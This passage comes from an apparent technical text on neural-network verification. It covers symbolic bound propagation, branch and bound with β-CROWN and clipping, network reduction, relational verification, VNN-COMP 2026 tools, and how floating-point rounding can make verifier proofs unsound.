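In each case, the solver fixes every ReLU as active or inactive. The network is then affine, and a linear program can check the property. With n unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. A stable ReLU has only one possible state, so each additional ReLU that the bounds prove stable halves this worst-case number.

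For example, in the modified three-neuron network from the section on recording equalities, Box's bounds are too loose to prove that z's ReLU is stable. A solver that starts from these bounds may therefore create a case for z < 0, even though no input makes z negative. SymBox's bounds rule out this case before the search begins.

Tighter bounds also help with ReLUs that remain unstable. A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent r = max(0, h) with a variable p that is either 0 or 1:

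- r ≥ 0 and r ≥ h
- r ≤ u·p
- r ≤ h − l·(1 − p)

Setting p = 1 forces r = h, and setting p = 0 forces r = 0. To avoid trying every combination of 0s and 1s, the solver first lets each p take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints on h and r then describe the triangle relaxation. At h = 0, the triangle's upper side, with slope λ, lies −λ·l above the ReLU. This gap is 0.6 for the interval [−1, 1.5] and 1.2 for [−2, 3], which is twice as wide. When the gaps are smaller, the solver can discard more combinations without examining them individually.

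The Relusplitter benchmark uses this dependence on stable neurons to make verification harder. It rewrites a network so that some stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function the network computes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes Relusplitter among the competition's problems.

### The Reluplex experiment

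In 2019, Li and colleagues measured how SymBox's bounds affect Reluplex, a solver that combines logical case analysis with linear arithmetic. They used one network from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each. They ran Reluplex with and without the bounds for five input points and five tolerances from 0.01 to 0.1. Computing the bounds took less than a second per query.

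| Input point | Reluplex alone | With SymBox bounds | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 879 s | 368 s | 2.4 |
| 2 | 8,451 s | 412 s | 20.5 |
| 3 | 1,615 s | 115 s | 14.0 |
| 4 | 1,831 s | 483 s | 3.8 |
| 5 | 20,216 s | 3,698 s | 5.5 |
| Total | 32,992 s | 5,076 s | 6.5 |

Two queries, both at tolerance 0.1, account for two thirds of the time saved. The time for point 2 fell from 6,513 to 141 seconds, a factor of 46, and the time for point 5 fell from 14,301 to 2,002 seconds.

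Nearly all the gain came from proofs of robustness. In 19 queries, both runs proved that no counterexample exists, and their total time fell from 31,571 to 4,529 seconds. In five queries, both runs found a counterexample, and the total fell only from 184 to 105 seconds. Two of these five took longer with the tighter bounds, going from 39 to 45 seconds and from 5 to 7. A proof has to cover every case, so removing cases directly reduces the work. The solver can stop at the first counterexample it finds, so the time to find one depends partly on the order in which it tries the cases. In the remaining query, the two runs gave contradictory answers, possibly because of a floating-point error.

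The experiment used one small network, and Li and colleagues did not run Reluplex with plain Box bounds for comparison. It therefore shows that good initial bounds can save a lot of time, but not how much of the saving comes from the symbolic map.

### Branch and bound on the example network

Many complete verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by dividing an input's range or by fixing the sign of an unstable ReLU's input in each part. It then computes new bounds for each part and keeps splitting any part that remains unproved.

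Splitting on a sign restores the equality that symbolic propagation lost at that ReLU, because the ReLU is stable within each branch.

Take the example network with x in [4, 6] and y in [4.5, 5], where h₂ = x − y is the only unstable neuron. SymBox gave the output the range [20, 27], and the exact range is [21.5, 26]. Splitting on the sign of h₂ gives two branches:

- If x ≥ y, the output is (2x + 3y) − (x − y) = x + 4y. Since y is at least 4.5, x must be too, so x lies in [4.5, 6] and the output in [22.5, 26].
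- If x ≤ y, the output is 2x + 3y. Since y is at most 5, x is too, so x lies in [4, 5] and the output in [21.5, 25].

Together the two ranges cover exactly [21.5, 26]. The lower bound improves on 21.2, the best that any convex relaxation of this neuron alone could give.

The result depends on using the split to shrink the range of x. If the verifier replaces the ReLU with its equality but keeps x in [4, 6], the second branch gives [21.5, 27], and the overall upper bound stays at 27. The verifier then cannot prove that the output is at most 26.5, and it has no unstable ReLU left to split. Each branch has exact expressions, but the inputs in it no longer form a box. To be complete, the verifier must account for the condition x ≤ y, for example by solving a linear program.

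### Using the split as a constraint

β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, brings such conditions into bound propagation with multipliers. In the branch x ≤ y, the difference x − y is never positive, so for any β ≥ 0,

2x + 3y ≤ 2x + 3y − β·(x − y) = (2 − β)·x + (3 + β)·y

Over the original box, the right-hand side is at most 27 − β when β ≤ 2 and at most 23 + β when β ≥ 2. The best choice is β = 2, which removes x and gives 5y ≤ 25, the exact bound.

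In principle, β-CROWN can tighten the bounds of hidden neurons in the same way. But there are far more hidden neurons than outputs, and Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) say in *Clip-and-Verify* that doing this at every split takes too much computation to be practical. Existing implementations therefore compute the hidden bounds once at the start and optimise only the final bound, so the hidden bounds don't benefit from later splits.

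Zhou and colleagues propose two ways to update the hidden bounds. The first, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box as the example did. For a constraint a₁·x₁ + … + aₙ·xₙ + c ≤ 0, it computes for each input xᵢ with a nonzero coefficient

−(c + Σ(j ≠ i) min aⱼ·xⱼ) / aᵢ

where each minimum is over the current range of xⱼ. This is an upper bound on xᵢ if aᵢ is positive and a lower bound if aᵢ is negative. For x − y ≤ 0, it gives x ≤ 5, and for y − x ≤ 0, it gives x ≥ 4.5. With a single constraint, the result is the smallest box that contains all the permitted inputs. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden neurons over the smaller box. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while propagating all the bounds again takes 10 seconds.

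The smaller box can still include inputs that violate the constraint. In the branch x ≥ y, clipping leaves x in [4.5, 6] and y in [4.5, 5], so the sign rule gives x − y a lower bound of −0.5, although the branch requires it to be at least 0. The second method, complete clipping, avoids this by finding the best multiplier for each neuron's bound. For one constraint, the best multiplier is either 0 or a value at which some input's coefficient becomes zero, like β = 2 above, so the program can find it by sorting these values. With several constraints, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues report that a general linear-programming solver took over 880 times as long per round, even when limited to ten iterations.

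For a neuron in a deeper layer, the condition h ≥ 0 may not be linear in the inputs. The verifier then requires a linear upper bound on h to be nonnegative, which is true of every input in the branch. With a symbolic map, it can instead clip the ranges of the free symbols. Suppose a later neuron is a₂ − 0.5, where a₂ is a free symbol s in [0, 1.5]. In the branch where this neuron is nonnegative, s is at least 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output must be active, so the ReLU that produces a₂ is stable throughout that branch, and the verifier can replace s with the ReLU's input, x − y.

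When a bound is too loose to prove a property, clipping can still use it to narrow the region that could contain a counterexample. Suppose the verifier must prove that the output is at most 26.2, but its only upper bound is DeepZ's 1.4x + 3.6y, which reaches 26.4. Any counterexample must satisfy 1.4x + 3.6y > 26.2, which requires x > 5.85 and y > 4.94. In that region x is greater than y, so the ReLU is active and the output is x + 4y. This never exceeds 26, so the verifier proves the property without a split.

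Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that combines the optimised slopes of α-CROWN with β-CROWN's multipliers. On three benchmarks where the verifier splits input ranges, they report these numbers of subproblems and total times:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
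| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, possibly on different hardware, so it is safer to compare the two kinds of clipping with each other. Complete clipping always leaves fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping, but on the last benchmark it takes more than twice as long.

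Clipping also helps when the verifier splits on ReLU signs, although the gains in solved problems are modest. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 photographs, β-CROWN verified 119 problems without clipping and 126 with it, out of at most 168. The largest benefit was on a hard control problem for a quadrotor. The verifier ran out of time after three days both without clipping and with relaxed clipping, but finished in about 29 hours with complete clipping.

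### Removing stable neurons before the search

Branch and bound may analyse the same network millions of times, so a smaller network makes every step faster. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) describes REDNet, a method that uses bounds to build a smaller network with exactly the same outputs on the input region.

REDNet deletes inactive neurons. For active ones, it multiplies the weights before and after them, which is the same substitution the symbolic map performs. On the first input box of the example network, where both ReLUs are active, this would reduce the network to x + 4y.

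In a larger network, deleting the active neurons would create connections that skip a layer, and many tools cannot handle those. REDNet therefore merges the active neurons in a layer into a smaller set, with one merged neuron for each neuron in the next affine layer. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a layer has five ReLUs, of which one is inactive, three are active and one is unstable. The two outputs depend on the active neurons only through two sums,

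- m₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1
- m₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7

where both inputs range over [−1, 1]. REDNet replaces the three active neurons with m₁ and m₂. Since m₁ can be as low as −1, REDNet adds 1 to it before the ReLU and subtracts 1 afterwards, so that the ReLU never changes its value. The layer now has three ReLUs instead of five. REDNet starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards, because the output layer is usually small and each reduced layer limits the number of merged neurons in the one before it.

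On twelve image classifiers, the reduced networks had on average 10.6 times fewer ReLUs, and up to 95 times fewer. Reducing the largest network from 286,820 ReLUs to about 7,200 took 3.5 seconds. But α,β-CROWN became only 1.5 times faster on average and verified 11 more properties. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in size, probably because stable neurons don't cause splits, so removing them makes each subproblem faster to bound but leaves the number of subproblems much the same. PRIMA, which solves large linear programs, ran about twice as fast on the reduced networks.

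Zhong and colleagues used CROWN's bounds to find the stable neurons, but using SymBox's bounds would also be sound. The bounds must hold over the whole input region. If they depend on a split, the reduced network is valid only in that branch.

### Lipschitz constants and pairs of executions

The bounds so far describe what a network can output over one region, but some properties limit how much the output may change between two inputs. Yang and colleagues extended symbolic propagation to such properties in 2021 by combining it with Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. They computed these constants by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, and implemented the combined method in a tool called PRODeep.

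A Lipschitz constant L that holds everywhere proves global robustness, because any two inputs within ε of each other have outputs within L·ε of each other. A Lipschitz constant K for the margin function can also speed up local robustness proofs for many images, because the verifier needs to compute it only once. If the margin at an image is m, no change to the image smaller than m/K can make the margin negative.

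The Lipschitz constant can be smaller on a smaller region. On the second input box, the example network's output has slopes (1, 4) where x ≥ y and (2, 3) where x ≤ y. Its constant under Euclidean distance is √17 ≈ 4.12 on the whole box but √13 ≈ 3.61 where x ≤ y. Yang and colleagues use constants tightened this way to help prove local robustness.

Symbolic propagation can also bound the difference between two executions directly. Suppose both inputs lie in the first input box of the example network, and their x and y values differ by d₁ and d₂, each in [−0.1, 0.1]. Both ReLUs are active in both executions, so the outputs differ by d₁ + 4·d₂, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Subtracting the two output ranges, both [16, 22], gives the looser bound [−6, 6].

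On the second input box, h₂ is unstable. Let Δh₂ = d₁ − d₂ be the difference between its values in the two executions, and let Δa₂ be the difference between the ReLU outputs. A ReLU cannot enlarge a difference or reverse its sign, so Δa₂ lies between 0 and Δh₂. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a relaxation that encloses Δa₂ between two lines, which here are 0.5·Δh₂ ± 0.1. With this relaxation, the output difference 2·d₁ + 3·d₂ − Δa₂ lies in [−0.6, 0.6].

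Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, SABRE, tightens such bounds by splitting on the sign of Δh₂ instead of the sign of h₂ in either execution. Whether Δh₂ ≥ 0 or Δh₂ ≤ 0, the output difference lies between d₁ + 4·d₂ and 2·d₁ + 3·d₂. Both expressions stay in [−0.5, 0.5], so two branches are enough to reach the exact range. In a small example from Fukuda and colleagues, splitting on a neuron in one execution gives an output difference in [−0.15, 0.15], while splitting on the neuron's difference between executions gives [−0.067, 0.15].

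SABRE is not complete, however. Fixing the sign of Δh₂ determines which side of zero Δa₂ is on but doesn't provide an equality, so some slack can remain even after SABRE has split every difference. Fukuda and colleagues report that, on 817 problems from aircraft control and image classification, SABRE solved more and took less time than methods that split individual neurons.

Until recently, the standard file format for verification problems could not express properties of several executions. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, can. The 2026 competition included two benchmarks with such properties, both based on ACAS Xu and each containing 50 problems.

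### Bounding methods in the 2026 competition

The competition compares complete and incomplete verifiers on the same problems, using cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026 it had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total. Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools, and the top six use the following methods.

| Place | Tool | Bounds | Splitting or refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with optimised slopes | branch and bound with β-CROWN and extra linear constraints; mixed-integer solver for smaller networks |
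| 2 | Vibecheck | bound propagation with optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets | branch and bound on a graphics processor; mixed-integer solver |
| 3 | PyRAT | several kinds of zonotope | input splits on small networks, ReLU splits on larger ones |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | abstraction of the network, with linear programs | case analysis that learns from failed cases |
| 5 | NNV | star sets | increasingly precise approximations, then exact analysis where possible |
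| 6 | CORA | zonotopes | input and ReLU splits together |

The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds, because the tools also differ in how they split, search for counterexamples and use hardware. Two lower-placed entries are slightly more informative. Agate, which combines plain Box bounds with input splitting, came thirteenth, but its developer partly blames a bug that produced invalid counterexamples. SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, came ninth.

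SymBox's rule of replacing an unstable ReLU with a free symbol does not appear in any of the thirteen descriptions. But the linear bounds in α,β-CROWN already carry exact expressions through affine layers and stable ReLUs, so adding a separate symbolic map would help little there. It would help much more in a solver that starts from plain intervals, as Agate does.

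## Keeping the analysis sound in floating point and affordable on large networks

The proofs so far treat weights, inputs and neuron values as real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so it rounds the result of most operations. Symbolic substitution can cancel two large terms exactly, but the network still computes both terms, and their rounding errors remain. A verifier that ignores these errors can report bounds that the deployed network violates.

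### A cancellation that leaves an error behind

Let x range over [0, 5], and let

- a = x + 100,000,000
- z = a − 100,000,000

Neither neuron can be negative in real arithmetic, so a ReLU after either one would be active. The symbolic map contains a ↦ x + 100,000,000. Substitution gives z = x, so SymBox computes the range [0, 5] for z.

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. At x = 5, the exact sum is 100,000,005, and the machine rounds it to the nearest number it can represent, 100,000,008. It then subtracts 100,000,000 and returns 8. It returns 0 for x ≤ 4 and 8 for every larger x. SymBox would wrongly verify that z never exceeds 5.

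Interval programs usually handle rounding error by outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With 32-bit outward rounding, Box puts a in [100,000,000, 100,000,008] and z in [0, 8], which contains both values the machine can return. Unlike SymBox, Box is sound here because it carries out the same operations as the network. Running Box in 64-bit arithmetic makes it unsound in this example, because it can then represent 100,000,005 exactly and also reports [0, 5].

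Rounding therefore matters in both the network's execution and the verifier's own computation, as Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Outward rounding of SymBox's coefficients accounts only for errors in the verifier's computation. In this example, SymBox makes no rounding errors, but its bound still doesn't hold for the network as the machine executes it.

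### Adding rounding errors to the expressions

To cover the network's execution, the verifier can add an error term for each operation before it substitutes. Miné replaces a floating-point sum X + Y with

[1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₁]·X + [1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₁]·Y + [−ε₂, ε₂]

where ε₁ bounds the relative error and ε₂ bounds the absolute error, which matters for numbers very close to zero. For 32-bit arithmetic that rounds to the nearest number, ε₁ can be 2⁻²⁴, so a term of 100 million contributes an error of up to 5.96. Applying the formula to both operations puts z in [−17.9, 22.9]. This is sound but loose, because the formula bases the subtraction's error on the size of its operands, although its result is small.

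The verifier can get a tighter bound from the spacing between adjacent floating-point numbers. Rounding to the nearest number changes a by at most half the spacing, so a = x + 100,000,000 + e, with e in [−4, 4]. The verifier can treat e as another free symbol. The subtraction adds no error, since the machine can represent both possible results, 0 and 8, exactly. Substituting for a gives z = x + e, with range [−4, 9]. Intersecting this range with the 32-bit Box interval gives [0, 8].

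| Method | Interval for z | Contains 0 and 8? |
|---|---|---|
| SymBox without rounding errors | [0, 5] | no |
| Box, 64-bit, outward rounding | [0, 5] | no |
| Box, 32-bit, outward rounding | [0, 8] | yes |
| Miné's formula for both operations | [−17.9, 22.9] | yes |
| SymBox with an error symbol | [−4, 9] | yes |
| SymBox with an error symbol, intersected with 32-bit Box | [0, 8] | yes |

The verifier has to use the widened interval when it classifies a ReLU. With [−4, 9] alone, it would treat a ReLU after z as unstable, but the intersection with Box shows that the ReLU is active on the machine too.

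The verifier must account for its own rounding separately. The product of two weights usually falls between two floating-point numbers, so the verifier stores both as the endpoints of an interval coefficient. This doubles the storage and weakens cancellation, because subtracting the coefficient [c⁻, c⁺] from itself gives [c⁻ − c⁺, c⁺ − c⁻] instead of 0, which leaves a small multiple of the symbol.

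Miné also gives a rule for turning interval coefficients back into ordinary ones. The analyser keeps the midpoint of each interval and moves the rest into the constant, using the bounds on the symbol. For example, [0.9, 1.1]·s with s in [0, 5] becomes s + [−0.5, 0.5]. This widens the range from [0, 5.5] to [−0.5, 5.5]. The loss is visible only because this coefficient is so imprecise.

### When the order of summation is unknown

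Floating-point addition can give different results in different orders. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 2. Starting with 16,777,216, adding the ones separately and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0. This is because neighbouring floating-point numbers just above 16,777,216, or 2²⁴, are 2 apart, so each addition of 1 rounds back to 16,777,216.

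Interval arithmetic with outward rounding is sound for the order of additions it follows. When it adds from left to right, every intermediate result is exact, so it returns [2, 2], which excludes 0. In the second order, it returns [0, 4]. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that interval bounds contain the machine's result if the verifier knows and follows the machine's order and precision. They also prove that if the machine may use any order, some sums have results outside the verifier's interval. They prove the same for the widened zonotope arithmetic that DeepZ uses, and DeepPoly has the same problem because it evaluates its final expressions with intervals.

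Szász and colleagues prove that adding the terms in decreasing order, or in decreasing order of absolute value, does not always give the lowest possible result. They suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard.

A verifier can instead use a standard error bound that holds for every order. For n terms tᵢ, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

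(n − 1)·u·Σ|tᵢ|

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. This assumes that the machine rounds each addition to the nearest number and never overflows. For the four terms above, the bound is about 6, so the result lies in [−4, 8]. This covers both orders but is much wider than the two results they give. For a neuron, the terms are products, which the machine also rounds, so their errors need to be included too.

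Even this bound depends on how the machine computes the layer. Some fast convolution algorithms, such as Winograd's, transform the inputs and weights first, so they round different intermediate values. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) therefore recommends that sound verifiers state which inference implementations their results cover.

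### False proofs in experiments

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver, on networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They took 32 images from each dataset and changed the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. They then searched for misclassified images inside the supposedly safe regions, using five implementations of convolution. They found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases, 32 of which used the Winograd implementation.

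These images were deliberately close to the point where the proof fails. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the adjusted ones, so the slack in its relaxation kept it from making the same mistakes. But when Jia and Rinard could also choose the weights, they built a network for which CROWN's robustness claim was false on all five implementations. They exploited the way verifiers often merge active ReLUs with the layers after them, which changes where rounding occurs. The symbolic map performs the same merging, and so does REDNet, the network-reduction method from the previous section. REDNet's original and reduced networks are therefore guaranteed to be equal only in real arithmetic.

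Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that rounding errors inside a verifier's solver can also produce false proofs. When Szász and colleagues reran their attack, it misled three optimisation-based verifiers, but those based on bound propagation detected the problem. Szász and colleagues' own networks, which behave differently depending on the machine's precision or summation order, were harder to verify. All ten verifier configurations they tested, including DeepPoly and DeepZ, missed at least two of these networks.

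The effects on the deployed networks were large. One digit classifier, run with the same library on a graphics processor (GPU), was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten. The order-dependent network that every verifier missed behaved normally in all eight environments tested, so its failure remained theoretical.

Murray tested a verified certifier that uses exact rational arithmetic and a Lipschitz constant of the kind described in the previous section. On three ordinary image classifiers, a search among images with standard 8-bit pixel values found no false certificates at the usual perturbation limits. Murray then modified the networks so that a large constant entered one layer and cancelled in the next, much as in the 100-million example. Accuracy hardly changed, but the search now found counterexamples to 0.25% of the certificates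 for digits, 2.5% for clothing images and 7.9% for CIFAR-10. Because the search was incomplete, the true shares may be higher.

These experiments suggest that rounding rarely invalidates a proof with a comfortable margin on a normally trained network. A proof about a network from an untrusted source, or one with a margin close to zero, needs an explicit error bound.

A verifier can use such a bound to keep the real-number analysis separate from the rounding analysis, as Murray does. It computes a lower bound on the margin in real arithmetic, then bounds how far the floating-point margin can differ from the real one anywhere in the region. The proof succeeds only if the first bound exceeds the second. SymBox could be used in the same way without changing its substitution rule.

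Another approach is to restrict the network's arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest making all activations multiples of a step s₀ and all weights multiples of a step s₁. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of s₀·s₁. If the total error is less than half of s₀·s₁, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of summation.

A verifier can also analyse the network's program code, including its floating-point operations, but general-purpose tools have difficulty with this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight such tools on 912 problems. A configuration of CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375, but also gave 69 wrong ones. The most successful configuration of ESBMC gave no wrong answers, but it solved only 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

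### The contradictory Reluplex result

In the 2019 experiment, Reluplex gave contradictory answers in one case, input point 4 with tolerance 0.05. On its own, it reported SAT after 1,236 seconds, meaning it had found a counterexample. With SymBox's bounds, it reported UNSAT after 442 seconds, meaning none exists. Li and colleagues say a floating-point error may be responsible.

Both runs reported SAT at tolerance 0.075 and UNSAT at 0.025, so the tolerance at which counterexamples first appear could lie on either side of 0.05, and these results do not show which answer at 0.05 is wrong. The error could be in Reluplex, in the added bounds or in the way the two programs exchange numbers. Li and colleagues point out that Reluplex's floating-point linear-programming solver can wrongly report that a set of constraints has no solution. But their soundness argument for symbolic propagation assumes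 that substitution composes linear operations correctly, which is guaranteed in real arithmetic but not in floating point.

Running the deployed network on a reported counterexample tests whether it is real. If the input lies inside the region and the output violates the property, an UNSAT answer to the same query is wrong for that network. If the output satisfies the property, the counterexample is false, although another may still exist. Programs that pass bounds to a solver should therefore save and recheck every counterexample. They should also round lower bounds down and upper bounds up before passing them on, because a bound that is slightly too tight can remove a real counterexample from the search.

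### Counting coefficients

The symbolic map needs one coefficient for each pair of neuron and free symbol. Suppose the network has m inputs, N neurons per layer, and K unstable ReLUs so far. The expressions for one layer then have up to N·(m + K) coefficients, and computing the next layer takes about N²·(m + K) multiplications. A feedforward verifier can discard the expressions of earlier layers when no later layer uses them, but must keep their symbols.

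The number of symbols depends strongly on the input region. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons from the section on precision, SymBox left 27 ReLUs unstable at tolerance 0.1 and 1,537 at tolerance 0.6. An output expression could therefore gain at most that many symbols at each tolerance, in addition to the inputs.

This table is still small, but larger networks need much larger ones. A layer of 20,000 neurons with 45,000 symbols has 900 million coefficients, which take up 7.2 GB in 64-bit arithmetic. Computing another layer of the same size requires a second table, and the two nearly fill the memory of a 16 GB machine. Interval coefficients would double the total.

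In the tests by Li and colleagues, zonotopes still ran out of memory on the network with 89,572 hidden neurons when the symbolic map was used, because they still had to store their own coefficients. Tracking 32 zonotopes at once made the memory problem worse. With the Apron library, that method ran out of memory on two of the seven fully connected networks, including the one with only 1,800 hidden neurons.

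### Forward expressions and back-substitution

Back-substitution stores less because it keeps only the weights of each affine layer and two lines for each ReLU. Each step multiplies a coefficient matrix by one earlier layer. If every layer has N neurons, this matrix has at most N² entries, however many ReLUs are unstable.

The disadvantage is that the verifier repeats the backward pass for every layer it bounds. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) gives the total time for a network of L layers as O(L²·N³). If a fraction p of the ReLUs is unstable, forward propagation takes about m·L·N² multiplications for the inputs and p·L²·N³/2 for the other symbols. Forward propagation is therefore faster when p and m are small, but its memory use grows with depth. With half the ReLUs unstable over 34 layers, the final forward table has about 17·N²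 coefficients for ReLU symbols alone.

Forward expressions are short when the network has few unstable ReLUs and only a few inputs, such as the five in the ACAS Xu networks. Back-substitution carries only nine rows back to the inputs when the verifier already has bounds for the hidden neurons and needs only nine margins.

Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on a small window of the previous layer, and a program that exploits this needs much less storage. In an example from Müller and colleagues, one neuron depends on 18 of the 50 neurons in the previous layer and 32 of the 72 in the layer before that. Their verifier, GPUPoly, stores only the coefficients inside these windows.

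A convolution also uses the same weights at every position, so a program can store them once. After back-substitution through a ReLU layer, however, each position needs its own coefficients, because the slope of each ReLU's line depends on that ReLU's bounds. Singh and colleagues calculate that for a 32 × 32 feature map, this takes 1,024 times as much storage as the shared weights.

### GPU implementations

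Back-substitution suits GPUs because it consists mainly of matrix multiplications. Müller and colleagues report that GPUPoly proved robustness for a 34-layer residual network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds. Implementations that used standard matrix routines ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons.

GPUPoly does all its calculations in interval arithmetic, and Müller and colleagues claim that its results hold for every rounding mode and order of operations. The theorem on unknown summation orders shows that intervals computed in a single order do not justify this claim, so GPUPoly would also need an error allowance that covers the other orders. Accounting for rounding can also reduce precision. Murray found that GPUPoly in 32-bit arithmetic could certify almost nothing on four of five image classifiers. Murray was comparing it with a competing method,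 but the result shows that halving the size of each coefficient to save memory can reduce the number of properties a verifier proves.

The more general library auto_LiRPA supports several bounding methods and stores convolutional coefficients as patches. The positions of the nonzero coefficients depend on the architecture, but not on the weights or the input region. For example, two successive convolutions with windows of width 3 always give a combined window of width 5. Scepter, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2026, therefore works out these positions once and generates a program that it can reuse for other weights and regions. This removes many of the pauses in which the GPU waits for the CPU to choose the next operation.

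The table shows how many of 44 networks each system completed with DeepPoly. The speedup is Scepter's average over the networks that both systems completed.

| System | Under 10,000 neurons (28) | 10,000 to 100,000 (7) | 100,000 to 1 million (7) | ResNet50, 2.94 million | VGG-16, 13.6 million | Scepter's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVAN | 26 | 0 | 0 | no | no | 22.3 |
| auto_LiRPA | 28 | 7 | 6 | no | no | 5.7 |
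| GPUPoly | 28 | 6 | 7 | no | no | 6.6 |
| Scepter | 28 | 7 | 7 | yes | yes | |

A run counts as completed if it returns bounds within 1,000 seconds and 80 GB of GPU memory. Those bounds may still be too loose to prove robustness, like SymBox's interval from −70,992 to 79,330 on the nine-layer digit network. For ResNet50 and VGG-16, Singh and colleagues mainly report running times and completed runs, not the share of images proved robust. The table therefore shows that DeepPoly can now run on these networks, but not how often it proves robustness on them.

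Singh and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, Scepter computes the same bounds as the general program. With floating-point rounding, the order of operations can change the result, so the proof does not show that the computed bounds are sound for a deployed network. Part of Scepter's speed advantage over GPUPoly may come from GPUPoly's use of interval arithmetic.

An experiment with input splitting gives better evidence that a faster analysis can prove more properties. When both tools used DeepPoly and the same splitting procedure, Scepter solved all 80 stability problems for a quadrotor controller, each within 19 seconds, while auto_LiRPA solved 12 within 25 seconds. On a second set of 36 control problems, with a limit of 100 seconds, Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA solved 32.

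The size of network that Scepter can analyse also depends heavily on the domain. With DeepZ, which carries its noise symbols forwards, it reached only ResNet18, with 558,000 neurons, while with DeepPoly it reached a network 24 times as large. SymBox's expressions grow in the same way as DeepZ's, so a GPU version of SymBox would probably reach a similar limit when many ReLUs are unstable.

### Limiting the size of the expressions

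A verifier can keep its expressions short by dropping symbols. To drop a symbol s from a neuron's expression, it replaces the term c·s with the interval that c·s can cover and adds this interval to the constant. The neuron's own bounds stay the same, but the dropped term can no longer cancel with other s terms in later layers.

ReluVal's constants had this effect in the section on unstable ReLUs, widening the range of p₁ + p₂ from [43, 54] to [41.5, 55.5].

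The general loss follows from the cancellation formula. Let s have half-width ρ and coefficient cⱼ in neuron j, and let a later neuron give neuron j the weight wⱼ. Dropping s from all these expressions increases the half-width of the later neuron's interval by

(Σ|wⱼ·cⱼ| − |Σ wⱼ·cⱼ|)·ρ

The increase is zero if all the products wⱼ·cⱼ have the same sign. A verifier that works only one layer at a time has no access to the later weights, but it can limit the increase by dropping the symbols with the smallest values of ρ·Σ|cⱼ|.

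Merging replaces several symbols with one. This loses no precision if the symbols always occur in the same proportion. For example, if s₁ and s₂ appear only in multiples of s₁ + s₂, the verifier can replace that sum with t. Otherwise, it can replace the merged part of each neuron's expression with its own new symbol. This leaves at most N merged symbols, one per neuron, but removes the relations between the merged parts. For the neurons s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂, this would bring back Box's loss of precision in the three-neuron network.

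A verifier that works backwards can stop at any layer before the inputs, substitute the numeric bounds of that layer's neurons, and still obtain a sound result. In the example network with y in [3, 4], stopping at the hidden layer gives the same output range as Box. GPUPoly computes such a bound at every step and keeps the tightest.

It is often better to skip work that cannot change a ReLU's classification. BoxPoly, a variant of DeepPoly, first computes plain interval bounds and uses back-substitution only for neurons that these bounds leave unstable. If the interval bounds already prove a ReLU stable, its line is exact and tighter bounds would not change it. Precision can suffer only where a later calculation uses the looser interval bounds directly. In tests by Singh and colleagues, GPUPoly completed ResNet50 with BoxPoly but could not with full DeepPoly.
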